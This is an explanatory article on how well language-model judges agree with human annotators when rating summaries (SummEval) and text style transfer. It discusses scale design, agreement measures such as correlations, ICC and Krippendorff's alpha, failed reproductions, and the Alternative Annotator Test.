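# Language models as raters of summaries and style transfer: 1-to-5 scales, instructions and agreement with human annotators

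## What is being rated, and how do human annotators do it?

Text evaluation is the branch of natural language processing that measures how good computer-written text is. To get scores they could trust, researchers have long paid people to read and rate the texts, often from 1 to 5. In recent years, many have instead used a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce language from a very large body of text. They show the model a text, describe a quality such as fluency, and ask for a number. A model used this way is called an LLM evaluator, or LLM judge.

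Researchers have tried using language models to rate the output of tasks including summarisation and style transfer. A summarisation system condenses a document, typically a news article. A style transfer system rewrites a sentence in another style, such as formal instead of casual or positive instead of negative, and should leave the rest of the content unchanged. The usual test of an LLM evaluator is how closely its scores follow those of human annotators, so the result depends heavily on what the annotators did and how far they agreed with one another.

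### Two texts and their scores

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. One of its examples, a short football article reprinted in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), reports that Manchester City want to sign Evangelos Patoulidis, a 14-year-old playmaker at the Belgian club Anderlecht. Arsenal and Barcelona have noticed him too. He turned down Barcelona's academy at 12 because his family wanted him to continue his studies, and City have talked to Anderlecht's chairman about compensation.

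The four-sentence summary covers the boy's reputation, the attention from Arsenal and Barcelona and his refusal of the academy, and ends with the claim that he "has attracted interest from Barcelona to Barcelona". It doesn't mention Manchester City, the buyer and the main news in the article. The summary scored 3 for coherence, 5 for consistency, 4 for fluency and 3 for relevance. The scores come without reasons, but one can guess at them. Consistency probably got a 5 because nothing in the summary contradicts the article. The clumsy last sentence probably lowered fluency by a point, and leaving out the buyer, a serious omission, probably lowered relevance.

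*Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the three usual ratings for style transfer with the sentence "Overall, it was horrible" and its positive rewrite, "Overall, it was great". A language model rated the pair. It gave 5 for the change of style, on a scale from 1 (identical styles) to 5 (completely different styles), and 5 out of 5 for fluency. It gave 1 for content, the top score on a scale from 0 (completely different topic) to 1 (identical topic).

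*Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) gives a messier example from real output. A reviewer wrote that they would not recommend a place until its management worked on friendliness and communication with residents. A system that had to make this positive produced "highly recommend this place while living in tempe and management". The sentiment changed as requested, but the output drops the friendliness and the residents, adds a place called Tempe that the review didn't mention, and is barely coherent. A single overall score would hide these differences, so annotators rate each quality (each "aspect") separately.

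### What a score from 1 to 5 means

Papers often call the 1-to-5 format a Likert scale, after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, but his scale combines answers to several statements. A respondent marks a degree of agreement with each statement in a set, usually eight or more, about one matter. The researcher adds up the answers, and the total is the scale. Each statement with its answer points is an item. A summary's fluency score is a single judgement on an ordered set of points, so the accurate name for that format is a Likert-type scale.

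Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3 but the scale does not define how much better. This matters when the scores are averaged. Suppose two raters give one summary 4 and 4, and another summary 3 and 5. Both average 4, but the summaries are tied only if the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. If the raters reserve 5 for exceptional summaries, so that the top step is twice as large as the step below it, the 5 should count as 6 and the second summary has the higher average, 4.5 to 4. If the top step is only half as large, the 5 should count as 4.5 and the second summary has the lower average, 3.75 to 4.

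Averaging ratings assumes that the points on the scale are evenly spaced (an "interval" scale) and, when the ratings come from several people, that they all space the points alike. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, explain why this assumption is easier to defend for Likert's summed scale. One person answers all the items, with the same labels under each, so it is at least plausible that the labels keep their spacing from one item to the next. This reasoning does not apply when a single item is averaged over different people, because one person's gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" may be wider than another's. SummEval's averages are of this less defensible kind, since each is the mean of three experts' ratings of one aspect.

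Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers from specialist conferences on text generation and found 85 that used rating or Likert scales, most commonly with five points. Of those 85 papers, 68 used statistics that treat the scores as evenly spaced, and only 3 of the 68 justified doing so. One paper used a Likert scale as Likert intended, by adding up the ratings for several items.

Statisticians disagree about how much harm it does to use standard tests on ordinal ratings. Amidei and colleagues cite Geoff Norman, who found that the tests hold up quite well on such data, and Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke, who collected cases in which they missed real effects, reported false ones or misjudged their size. A cautious researcher can use the median or the most frequent score, or fit a model designed for ordered categories. The choice probably matters little when the differences between systems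 are large, but it might decide which system wins when they differ by a tenth of a point.

### The aspects

The four SummEval aspects and the three style transfer aspects differ in what annotators must do and which texts they must read.

| Task | Aspect | What the annotator judges | What the annotator must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Coherence | Whether the sentences together form an organised whole | The summary |
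| Summaries | Consistency (faithfulness) | Whether the source supports every claim | The summary and the article |
| Summaries | Fluency | Whether each sentence is well formed | The summary |
| Summaries | Relevance | Whether the summary selects the important content and omits the rest | The summary and the article |
| Style transfer | Style strength | How far the rewrite achieves the requested style | The rewrite, sometimes also the original |
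| Style transfer | Content preservation | How well the rewrite keeps what the style change did not require it to alter | The rewrite and the original |
| Style transfer | Fluency (naturalness) | Whether the rewrite reads as if a person wrote it | The rewrite, sometimes also the original |

Fabbri and colleagues took their wording for coherence and fluency largely from the Document Understanding Conference, an older series of shared summarisation tasks. A coherent summary builds from sentence to sentence and is not "just a heap of related information". Fluency covers problems within individual sentences, such as fragments, missing words and stray capitals. Consistency is judged against the article, so a summary that faithfully repeats a newspaper's mistake is consistent. Annotators rating relevance had to mark summaries down for redundancy and excess detail.

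These four qualities are defined separately but overlap in practice. A summary that repeats itself should lose points for relevance, but if the repetition also makes it read badly, a rater has reason to lower fluency or coherence as well. The wording of the definitions can add to the overlap. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) defines the SummEval aspects and, under consistency, has the rater consider whether the summary does "reproduce all facts accurately". A rater who emphasizes "all" will mark down consistency for omissions, although omissions are a matter of relevance.

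*Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summarisation in many languages, reports that agreement between annotators on the four-aspect scheme was close to zero in earlier trials, apparently because they could not tell the four aspects apart. The study kept only coherence and consistency.

The style transfer aspects have a different problem, which is that researchers do not all define them the same way. Mir and colleagues define style strength, which they call "style transfer intensity", as the difference in style between the original and the rewrite. Ostheimer and colleagues define it as the closeness of the rewrite to the target style. When the only styles are positive and negative, the two definitions are nearly equivalent. With more styles, a rewrite can differ greatly from the original and still miss the requested style, and a rating of difference alone does not show which style the rewrite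 moved toward.

Content preservation is harder still. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) gives a formality example in which "Gotta see both sides of the story" becomes "You have to consider both sides of the story". A rater can reasonably expect this rewrite to keep the whole meaning. In the paper's sentiment example, a screen that is just the right size becomes one that is too small. A rater who takes "content" in its ordinary sense should give this rewrite a low score, because it contradicts the original. By the conventions of the task, though, the opinion counts as style and only the topic (a screen, its size) counts as content, so the rewrite would earn a high score. A rewrite that turns "horrible" into "great" gets a good score only under the same convention. Raters who have not learned it will disagree for reasons unrelated to the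 quality of the text.

### The SummEval ratings

Fabbri and colleagues drew 100 articles at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories with human-written bullet-point summaries. They collected a summary of each article from each of 16 summarisation systems, 1,600 in total. (Haldar and Hockenmaier count 1,700, perhaps because the published results list 17 sets of outputs, two of them from variants of one system.) Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary on all four aspects, producing 12,800 sets of four scores.

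The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each had to be located in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia and have at least 10,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of 97% or higher. Pay averaged 12 dollars an hour. The experts had all written about summarisation, two in conference papers and the third in a senior thesis. Both groups worked from the same instructions. Annotators saw each article beside five summaries in random order. One was always the reference summary that came with the article, which gave every batch a common point of comparison.

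In the first round, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.413 for the experts and 0.492 for the crowd. The experts then did a second round. If one expert's score differed from a colleague's by more than 2 points while the other experts were within a point of each other, that expert had to recheck the score. All the experts reviewed any other case with scores more than 2 points apart. They could see one another's first-round scores, and they discussed the contested ones. Their alpha rose to 0.713.

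That last figure comes from experts who had already seen each other's answers. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that this could pull scores towards the first-round average, although they encouraged the experts to stay critical. A fourth expert who was new to the summaries would probably have agreed less with the other three than they did with each other.

Agreement also differs widely between aspects, which a single coefficient doesn't show. In 2025, Haldar and Hockenmaier recomputed alpha for each aspect, using a version for ordinal scores. The experts reached 0.798 on consistency, 0.588 on fluency and 0.398 on relevance. The crowd workers were between 0.48 and 0.51 on every aspect, so on relevance the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did. Reporting one figure per group suggests that the original 0.713 pools the four aspects. If so, part of it may reflect a shared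 habit of scoring consistency and fluency higher than coherence and relevance.

Crowd workers agreed moderately with each other, at a steady 0.5, but hardly at all with the experts, so their agreement is weak evidence that their ratings were sound. Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha between the two groups of at most 0.247 on any aspect. Fabbri and colleagues, who first averaged the scores within each group, found a correlation close to zero. Three summaries of one story illustrate the disagreement. A guard slips on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace while a tourist films him. The first summary is good. The second uses pronouns so carelessly that the tourist seems to be the one who slips, and it says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The third has its facts right but repeats a word, as in "caught on camera camera camera".

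| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and accurate | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Well written and accurate | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Confused pronouns, wrong facts | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Confused pronouns, wrong facts | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Accurate but repetitive | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
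| Accurate but repetitive | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts marked each summary down on the aspect where it was at fault. The crowd workers' averages over the four aspects were 3.6, 3.5 and 3.05, so the accurate summary scored only 0.1 points higher than the one with factual errors. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that crowd workers formed one general impression and let it influence all four scores. The researchers used only the expert ratings when they later tested automatic metrics.

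The expert ratings have their own weakness, because many of them are at the top of the scale. On consistency, 12 of the 17 sets of outputs average above 4.8, so the ratings show almost no difference between a large part of the benchmark's summaries on that aspect. The low ratings come mostly from a few systems, including one that averages 3.27. The gap between that system and those above 4.8 would remain under most plausible spacings of the scale points, but the gap between two variants of the Pegasus system on coherence, 4.16 against 4.09, might not.

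The human-written reference summaries average 3.26 on coherence, well below Pegasus. Many were separate bullet points joined together, and some included links and teasers for other stories, which the annotators treated as invented content.

It is possible to analyse the same scores without assuming equal steps. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, did so with a many-facet Rasch model, a tool from psychometrics. For two neighbouring scores *c* and *c* + 1, the model sets

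log [ P(score = *c* + 1) / P(score = *c*) ] = θ − ρ − δ − τ*c*

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of earning high scores on that aspect, and τ*c* the threshold between the two scores. Each of the four steps on the scale has its own threshold, so the steps may differ in size. A strict rater has a high ρ, which lowers the odds of the higher score at every step.

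Cong and colleagues fitted this model to all eight human raters. Its predictions still had a root mean square error of about 0.89 points, so rater severity and aspect difficulty explain only some of the variation in scores. They then classed a summary-aspect pair as hard if the raters' scores deviated from the model's predictions by more than the median amount. By this measure, 57.3% of the coherence pairs were hard, compared with 50.8% for consistency, 48.9% for fluency and 43.0% for relevance.

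Relevance is the least erratic aspect in this analysis but has the lowest expert alpha, 0.398. The two results do not strictly conflict, because five of the eight raters here were crowd workers, and alpha depends on how much the summaries vary as well as on how much the raters disagree. Still, the 0.398 is weaker evidence that people find relevance hard to rate than it first appears.

### Ratings of style transfer

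Mir and colleagues collected a smaller set of human ratings for style transfer, on much shorter texts. Three systems rewrote sentences from reviews on Yelp, a website where customers review businesses, turning negative sentences positive and positive ones negative. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated 244 outputs per system on each aspect, half in each direction, for 732 outputs in all. The sentences average nine words and have at most fifteen, according to Ostheimer and colleagues, who later reused these ratings to test language models.

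Mir and colleagues looked for ways of asking the question that would make raters agree, and they tried a different one for each aspect. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, another coefficient that corrects for chance agreement.

For content preservation, Mir and colleagues suspected that raters disagreed about which words were style and which were content. They trained a simple classifier to separate positive from negative reviews, then replaced the words that most influenced its decisions with a placeholder. If "incompetent" in the original became "amazing" in the rewrite, the rater saw the same blank in both and compared the remaining text on a scale from 1 to 5. Average kappa improved from 0.173 to 0.297 but was still low. With this method, the classifier's word list determines what counts as style, and they kept the list conservative to avoid blanking out content. The method suits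 sentiment, where a handful of adjectives carry the style, better than it would suit formality, where style words are harder to separate from content words.

Agreement on naturalness improved more. When workers scored naturalness from 1 to 5 and the researchers split the scores into natural and unnatural, kappa averaged 0.170 or 0.312, depending on the cutoff. When workers chose the more natural of the original and the rewrite, without knowing which was which, kappa averaged 0.526, ranging from 0.259 for one system's output to 0.741 for another's.

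Workers who scored the difference in style between the two sentences agreed no better on style strength than workers who scored the rewrite alone. These kappas are not directly comparable with the SummEval alphas, because Fleiss' kappa in its ordinary form treats a 4 against a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5.

Mir and colleagues described their procedure, but most of the field did not. Briakou and colleagues reviewed 97 style transfer papers, 86 of them from leading venues, and found human evaluation in 69. Of these evaluations, 45% don't make clear who the annotators were, calling them only "human judges" or "individuals", and 42% don't give the number of ratings per text. Of the evaluations that used crowd workers, only 31% included any quality control. Only 20% of the papers report agreement between annotators, and four released their ratings. Briakou and colleagues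 estimate that if every paper had released its ratings, the field would have had more than 10,000 human judgements per aspect, enough to train and test dedicated evaluation models.

The protocols also differ so much that scores from separate papers can rarely be compared. Five-point scales were the most common choice, used by 19 of the 40 papers that had annotators rate style directly, 25 of 45 for meaning and 26 of 45 for fluency. The rest used two points, three points, ten points, or ranges such as −3 to 3. Researchers used at least six names for each aspect, and only 19% of the papers took their way of rating style from earlier work. Many datasets define the style only by example, and Briakou and colleagues point out that the instructions to annotators may then be the only explicit account of it. A paper that omits those instructions may therefore leave the style undefined.

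*A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) continued this work with a paper-by-paper table that marks the human evaluations in several well-known 2020 papers as inadequately specified. Other text generation research has similar gaps. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey in which 18% of 135 papers included an analysis of agreement.

### When a second evaluation contradicts the first

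Agreement within one group of annotators does not show whether the same person would give the same score again, or whether a new group following the same protocol would reach the same result. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks contain no data on how consistently each human rater repeats a score, although researchers have begun to measure this for models.

ReproNLP is a series of shared tasks in which teams repeat published human evaluations under closely matched conditions. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025), a paper for the GEM workshop on evaluating generated text, examines three evaluations that two teams had each repeated with contradictory results. In one, annotators rated summaries of recorded meetings in which four people design a remote control. They scored informativeness, meaning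 whether a summary contained the key information from the conversation, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for human-written summaries and for six systems, five of which are versions of one model called PGN.

| Source of the summaries | Original study | First reproduction | Second reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.70 | 2.40 | 4.60 |
| HMNet | 3.52 | 2.20 | 2.68 |
| PGN, all annotations | 3.33 | 2.53 | 1.85 |
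| PGN, keyword annotations | 3.20 | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| PGN, redundancy annotations | 3.15 | 3.00 | 1.90 |
| PGN, topic annotations | 3.05 | 2.28 | 1.85 |
| PGN, plain | 2.92 | 2.18 | 1.53 |

The second reproduction correlates with the original at 0.99, while the first correlates at 0.01 with the original and −0.03 with the second. In the first reproduction, the human-written summaries rank below two versions of PGN, although they ranked first by a wide margin in the other two studies.

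Even the successful reproduction matches the original less closely than a correlation of 0.99 implies. Its annotators scored the six systems about 1.2 points lower on average than the original annotators did, which on a five-point scale is the difference between middling and poor. Correlation does not capture that kind of shift. The human-written summaries also raise the correlation because they scored far above the rest. For the six systems alone, it is about 0.88.

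The cause of the problem in the first reproduction is uncertain. Scores always vary somewhat between samples of annotators, but Huidrom and Belz think that an unlucky sample would not produce a correlation of almost exactly zero with every other set of results. They suspect a coding error that detached the scores from their summaries. In another of their cases, which concerned summaries of basketball games, one reproduction correlated negatively with the original on all three criteria (−0.57 for coherence), and they suggest that a bug may have reversed the sign of the scores. Neither explanation has been confirmed. Huidrom and Belz picked these cases because the reproductions clashed, so the cases don't show how often human evaluations fail to replicate. They do show that a failed evaluation can produce results that look ordinary on their own, such as averages between 2.18 and 3.00.

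Huidrom and Belz used language models to decide which reproduction to believe. They gave the annotators' task to nine panels of four models each. Every panel's scores correlated with the original study's at 0.89 or higher and with the second reproduction's at 0.94 or higher, but correlations with the first reproduction's ranged from −0.15 to 0.06. They concluded that the first reproduction was faulty, which seems right, because the original annotators, the second team's annotators and all nine panels ranked the human-written summaries first. Using models this way reverses the usual practice of using human scores to judge whether a model's scores can be trusted.

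## How is agreement measured, and how much is enough?

Two raters can rank a set of texts in roughly the same order and still give them different scores, as two of the groups that rated the meeting summaries did. Researchers who compare a language model with human annotators usually report a correlation, which doesn't measure such differences.

### Order and absolute scores

Pearson's *r* is the covariance of two raters' scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, whatever the slope and height of that line. Like an average, it treats the points of the scale as evenly spaced. Spearman's rho avoids that assumption by replacing the scores with ranks before computing the same quantity. Kendall's tau compares texts two at a time. A pair is concordant if both raters prefer the same text and discordant if they prefer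 different ones, and without ties

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a model ranks five summaries as the humans do, except that it swaps the best two. Nine of the ten pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is 0.8, while rho is 0.9. Tau usually comes out lower than rho, so a tau of 0.5 in one paper can mean closer agreement than a rho of 0.55 in another.

Now suppose that humans and a model score five summaries like this:

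| Summary | Humans | Model | Average of the two | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 0.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The model's score is always 2.5 plus half the human score, so all three correlations are 1. But the model gives the worst summary a 3, and its mean absolute error (MAE) is 1 point. To compare errors on scales of different lengths, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide by the range of the scale:

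nMAE = MAE / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Here this normalised error is 1/4, or 0.25.

An error of 1 point matters more when the summaries are all of similar quality than when they range from terrible to excellent. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) takes this into account. Li and colleagues treat each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the text, an effect of the rater and a residual. An analysis of variance then gives a mean square for each source of variation: *T* for texts, *R* for raters and *E* for the residual. With *n* texts and *k* raters, the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater is

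ICC(A,1) = (*T* − *E*) / [*T* + (*k* − 1)*E* + (*k*/*n*)(*R* − *E*)]

For the five summaries, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The averages in the table lie 1.5, 0.75, 0, 0.75 and 1.5 points from the overall mean of 3.5. The squares of these distances add up to 5.625. Multiplying by the two raters gives 11.25, and dividing by *n* − 1 = 4 gives *T* = 2.8125.
2. The humans average 3 and the model averages 4, each half a point from the overall mean. The squares add up to 0.5. Multiplying by the five texts gives 2.5, and dividing by *k* − 1 = 1 leaves *R* = 2.5.
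3. The squared distances of all ten scores from 3.5 add up to 15. Subtracting 11.25 and 2.5 leaves 1.25, and dividing by (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1) = 4 gives *E* = 0.3125.
4. ICC(A,1) = (2.8125 − 0.3125) / (2.8125 + 0.3125 + 0.4 × 2.1875) = 2.5/4 = 0.625.

A related figure, ICC(A,*k*), is the reliability of the average of all *k* raters' scores. It equals (*T* − *E*) / [*T* + (*R* − *E*)/*n*], which is 0.77 here. Averages are more reliable than single scores, so papers need to state which version they report.

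The ICC is below 1 partly because the model is lenient. Subtracting a point from each of its scores raises the ICC to 0.83 and lowers the mean error to 0.6 points. The rest of the gap arises because the model uses only half the range that the humans use. Doubling its scores and subtracting 5 would reproduce the human scores exactly. A model with a high correlation and a poor ICC may therefore need only recalibration on some human-rated texts, but no rescaling can fix a low correlation. Without recalibration, someone who rejects every summary scoring below 4 would accept summary C, which the humans gave a 3.

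Krippendorff's alpha, which the SummEval researchers used for their annotators, also falls when raters differ in severity. It is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the version of alpha for evenly spaced scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same text. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, whichever texts they belong to. For the five summaries, the two values are 1.5 and 3.33, so alpha is 0.55. The ordinal version measures the distance between two scores by how many ratings lie between them.

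Alpha was designed for human raters, and Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that it measures reliability only if the raters are interchangeable and nobody knows the correct answers. Neither condition holds if the human scores are the standard the model has to meet. They add that the correction for chance suits random mistakes, while a model tends to repeat the same mistake, and no agreement coefficient can detect this repetition by itself.

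No single number fully measures agreement. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports alpha together with the mean signed error and the mean absolute error. Its results for sentiment, rated from 1 to 7, show why the signed error is not enough. The mean signed error of TextBlob, a rule-based program, was only 0.02 points from zero, compared with 0.07 for the language models. But TextBlob's errors on individual sentences were larger and mostly cancelled out.

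### Within an article, over all summaries or between systems

A correlation also depends on which texts go into it. SummEval has 16 summaries of each of 100 articles, so a researcher can calculate three different figures:

- the correlation among the 16 summaries of one article, averaged over the articles
- the correlation over all 1,600 summaries at once
- the correlation between the 16 systems' average scores

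These can differ even in sign. In the following invented case, three systems summarise an easy article and a hard one.

| System | Easy article, humans | Easy article, model | Hard article, humans | Hard article, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Pearson's *r* is 0.86 over all six summaries, but −1 within each article and across the systems' averages. The model's ratings reflect that one article is harder to summarise, but they rank the systems backwards.

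The correlation between systems is often the highest of the three, because averaging over 100 articles cancels much of the random error in individual scores. But it has only one data point per system, so with 16 systems an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.93. A developer who only wants to know which system is better can use it, with that uncertainty in mind. Picking the best of several summaries of one article requires a high correlation within articles, and filtering out bad summaries with a fixed cutoff requires absolute agreement.

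### Ties and scores bunched at the top

Ties are unavoidable on a five-point scale. Elangovan and colleagues note that if a rater scores 100 texts from 1 to 5, at least 20 of them must share a score. Researchers disagree about how well rank correlations handle ties.

Ties distort correlations most when nearly all the scores are the same, as they are for consistency in SummEval. Suppose humans give nine summaries a 5 and one a 3, and a model puts the same summary last but gives ten different scores. The model never contradicts the humans, but Spearman's rho is only 0.52, and tau-b, the usual version of Kendall's tau for tied data, is 0.45. If the model instead ranks the poor summary sixth from the bottom, tau-b falls to −0.05, so one summary decides whether the model appears moderately good or useless. If all the summaries of an article get a 5, the correlation for that article is undefined.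 Researchers must then leave the article out or count its correlation as zero, and their choice changes the average.

Simple percentage agreement can be high even when a rater fails to detect any errors. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a model checked whether 105 responses described their own methods faithfully. It labelled every response faithful, which matched the researchers' labels on 102 responses but missed all three inaccurate ones. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two raters, is 0 for those labels.

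*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in a grammar benchmark, where raters had to find faulty sentence pairs. A panel of three model ratings agreed with the human verdicts 94.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for a single human judge. But the panel found only 11% of the faulty pairs, while the human found 47%. Evaluating factual consistency is similar, since errors are rare and the evaluator's task is to find them.

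### What a human would score

Krippendorff's rule of thumb is an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Many human ratings of text fall short of that, including the SummEval experts' ratings of relevance. It seems unreasonable to demand more of a model than of the people it would replace, so researchers often compare the model's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other.

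Comparing a model's correlation with the average of several annotators to the correlation between two individual annotators makes the model look better than it is. Suppose that any two annotators correlate at 0.5 and make independent errors. One annotator would then correlate at 0.61 with the average of three others, because averaging cancels some of their errors. A model that also reaches 0.61 is therefore only as good as a single annotator. Even a model that always gave a summary's true quality would reach only 0.87, because the average still contains some error.

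*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives this explanation for its own results. Its model's ratings correlated with the average of three annotators' ratings at 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful it was, both higher than the agreement between individual annotators. For categorical labels, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that comparing models with the majority vote of three human coders, instead of with each coder separately, raised alpha by 0.08 on average.

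### The Alternative Annotator Test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) hold the model and a human to the same standard so that the comparison is fair. Their test, called the alt-test, gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can replace human annotators.

1. At least three people and the model rate the same texts. Between 50 and 100 texts are usually enough.
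2. The researcher leaves out one annotator. For each text, the researcher measures how far the model's score is from the remaining annotators' scores, and how far the left-out annotator's score is from them. For 1-to-5 ratings the distance is the root mean square difference.
3. The researcher calculates the share of texts on which the model is at least as close as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
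4. Because a model is cheaper, the researcher subtracts an allowance, ε, from the annotator's share. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. A paired t-test shows whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's reduced share. If so, the model wins against that annotator.
6. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 5 for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The proportion of annotators the model beats is its winning rate, and it passes with a rate of at least 0.5.

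For example, three experts might score a summary 4, 5 and 5, while the model gives it a 5. When the expert who gave the 4 is left out, the model matches the other two exactly and that expert is one point away, so the model is closer. When an expert who gave a 5 is left out, that expert and the model tie because they gave the same score.

Suppose the model is closer than an expert on 20% of the texts, the expert is closer on 30%, and they tie on the other half. The model's share is 0.7 and the expert's is 0.8. The expert is better, but by less than the allowance, ε, of 0.2. With 100 texts the t-statistic is about −1.4, which is not enough for the model to win. With 200 it is about −2.0 and the model wins, before the correction for multiple tests. A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, if the researcher has enough data to show that the gap is smaller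 than ε.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six models from 2024 or earlier. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. SummEval was among the hardest, and the table gives each model's results on it. The average advantage probability is the model's share from step 3, averaged over the annotators. The last column gives the mean winning rate over 100 random samples of 100 ratings, with four rated examples in the prompt.

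| Model | Pearson's *r* with the experts | Average advantage probability | Winning rate, no examples | Winning rate, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0 | not tested |
| Mistral v3 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0 | not tested |

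Without examples, no model beat a single expert. With four examples, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on average, apparently because the examples led them to use the scale more like the experts did. Asking the models to reason step by step helped much less, with a highest winning rate of 0.03.

In the table, Mistral has the best advantage probability but by far the worst correlation. This is because of its ratings for consistency, an aspect on which 89% of the human scores are 5 and only Mistral gave 5s about as often. Its advantage probability for consistency was 0.87, against about 0.45 for the other models. A program that gave every summary a 5 would also do well on this measure. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each aspect separately and, where the scores are this lopsided, giving more weight to texts with rare scores.

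When they did separate the aspects, most models passed on coherence and relevance and failed on consistency and fluency. Passing on relevance doesn't show that the models were good at it, because the experts agreed with each other much less on relevance than on consistency, which made a human expert easier to match. On every aspect, though, the experts' second round of scoring probably made each of them harder to beat than an independent expert would have been.

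The result also depends heavily on ε. In an analysis of four models, Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all the models passed on every dataset except SummEval when ε was above 0.3, and that all of them failed on every dataset except one of restaurant star ratings when ε was below 0.05. The suggested values lie between these two and reflect a judgement about how much quality to give up for a lower cost. Someone who rates summaries of medical records might reasonably choose a smaller ε.

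The test also assumes that the annotators as a group are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under the root-mean-square measure always gives the annotators' average, so a model scores worse for catching an error the annotators missed.

A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), is for data in which different people rated different texts, as is common with crowd workers. On 20 datasets, models that passed with 300 texts had usually passed with about 100, and the paper recommends using at least 100.

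### When the annotators are unsure

The alt-test and the correlations are both hard to interpret when annotators disagree a lot. Elangovan and colleagues showed this by sorting texts by how much the annotators agreed. Their clearest figures come from MNLI, a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the five people's majority answer with Claude 3 Sonnet's majority answer over repeated runs.

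| Sentence pairs | Share of the data | Alpha among humans | Alpha, human majority and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to agree with people slightly better than they agree with each other, but this is because of the sentences that people found difficult. On the sentences where all five people gave the same answer, the model agrees with them less than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in SummEval's 1-to-5 ratings and reproduced it with a simulated rater that answered at random. If two people disagree about a text, a random third answer matches one of them or neither, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other.

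The comparison on unanimous sentences is a little unfair to the model. The human alpha there is 1 because the researchers selected sentences on which all five people agreed, and a sixth person would probably not have matched them every time. The percentages are more informative. The model gave a different answer from all five people on 11% of the unanimous sentences in MNLI, and on 20% of those in a similar dataset called SNLI. All five people may have been wrong in some of these cases, but the disagreements can't be seen in the overall alpha of 0.72.

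Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for texts the annotators were certain about and texts they were uncertain about. For matters of perception, such as readability, they also propose comparing the whole distribution of the model's ratings with that of the human ratings, so that a model scores well if its ratings vary on the same texts where people's ratings do.

### More than one defensible score

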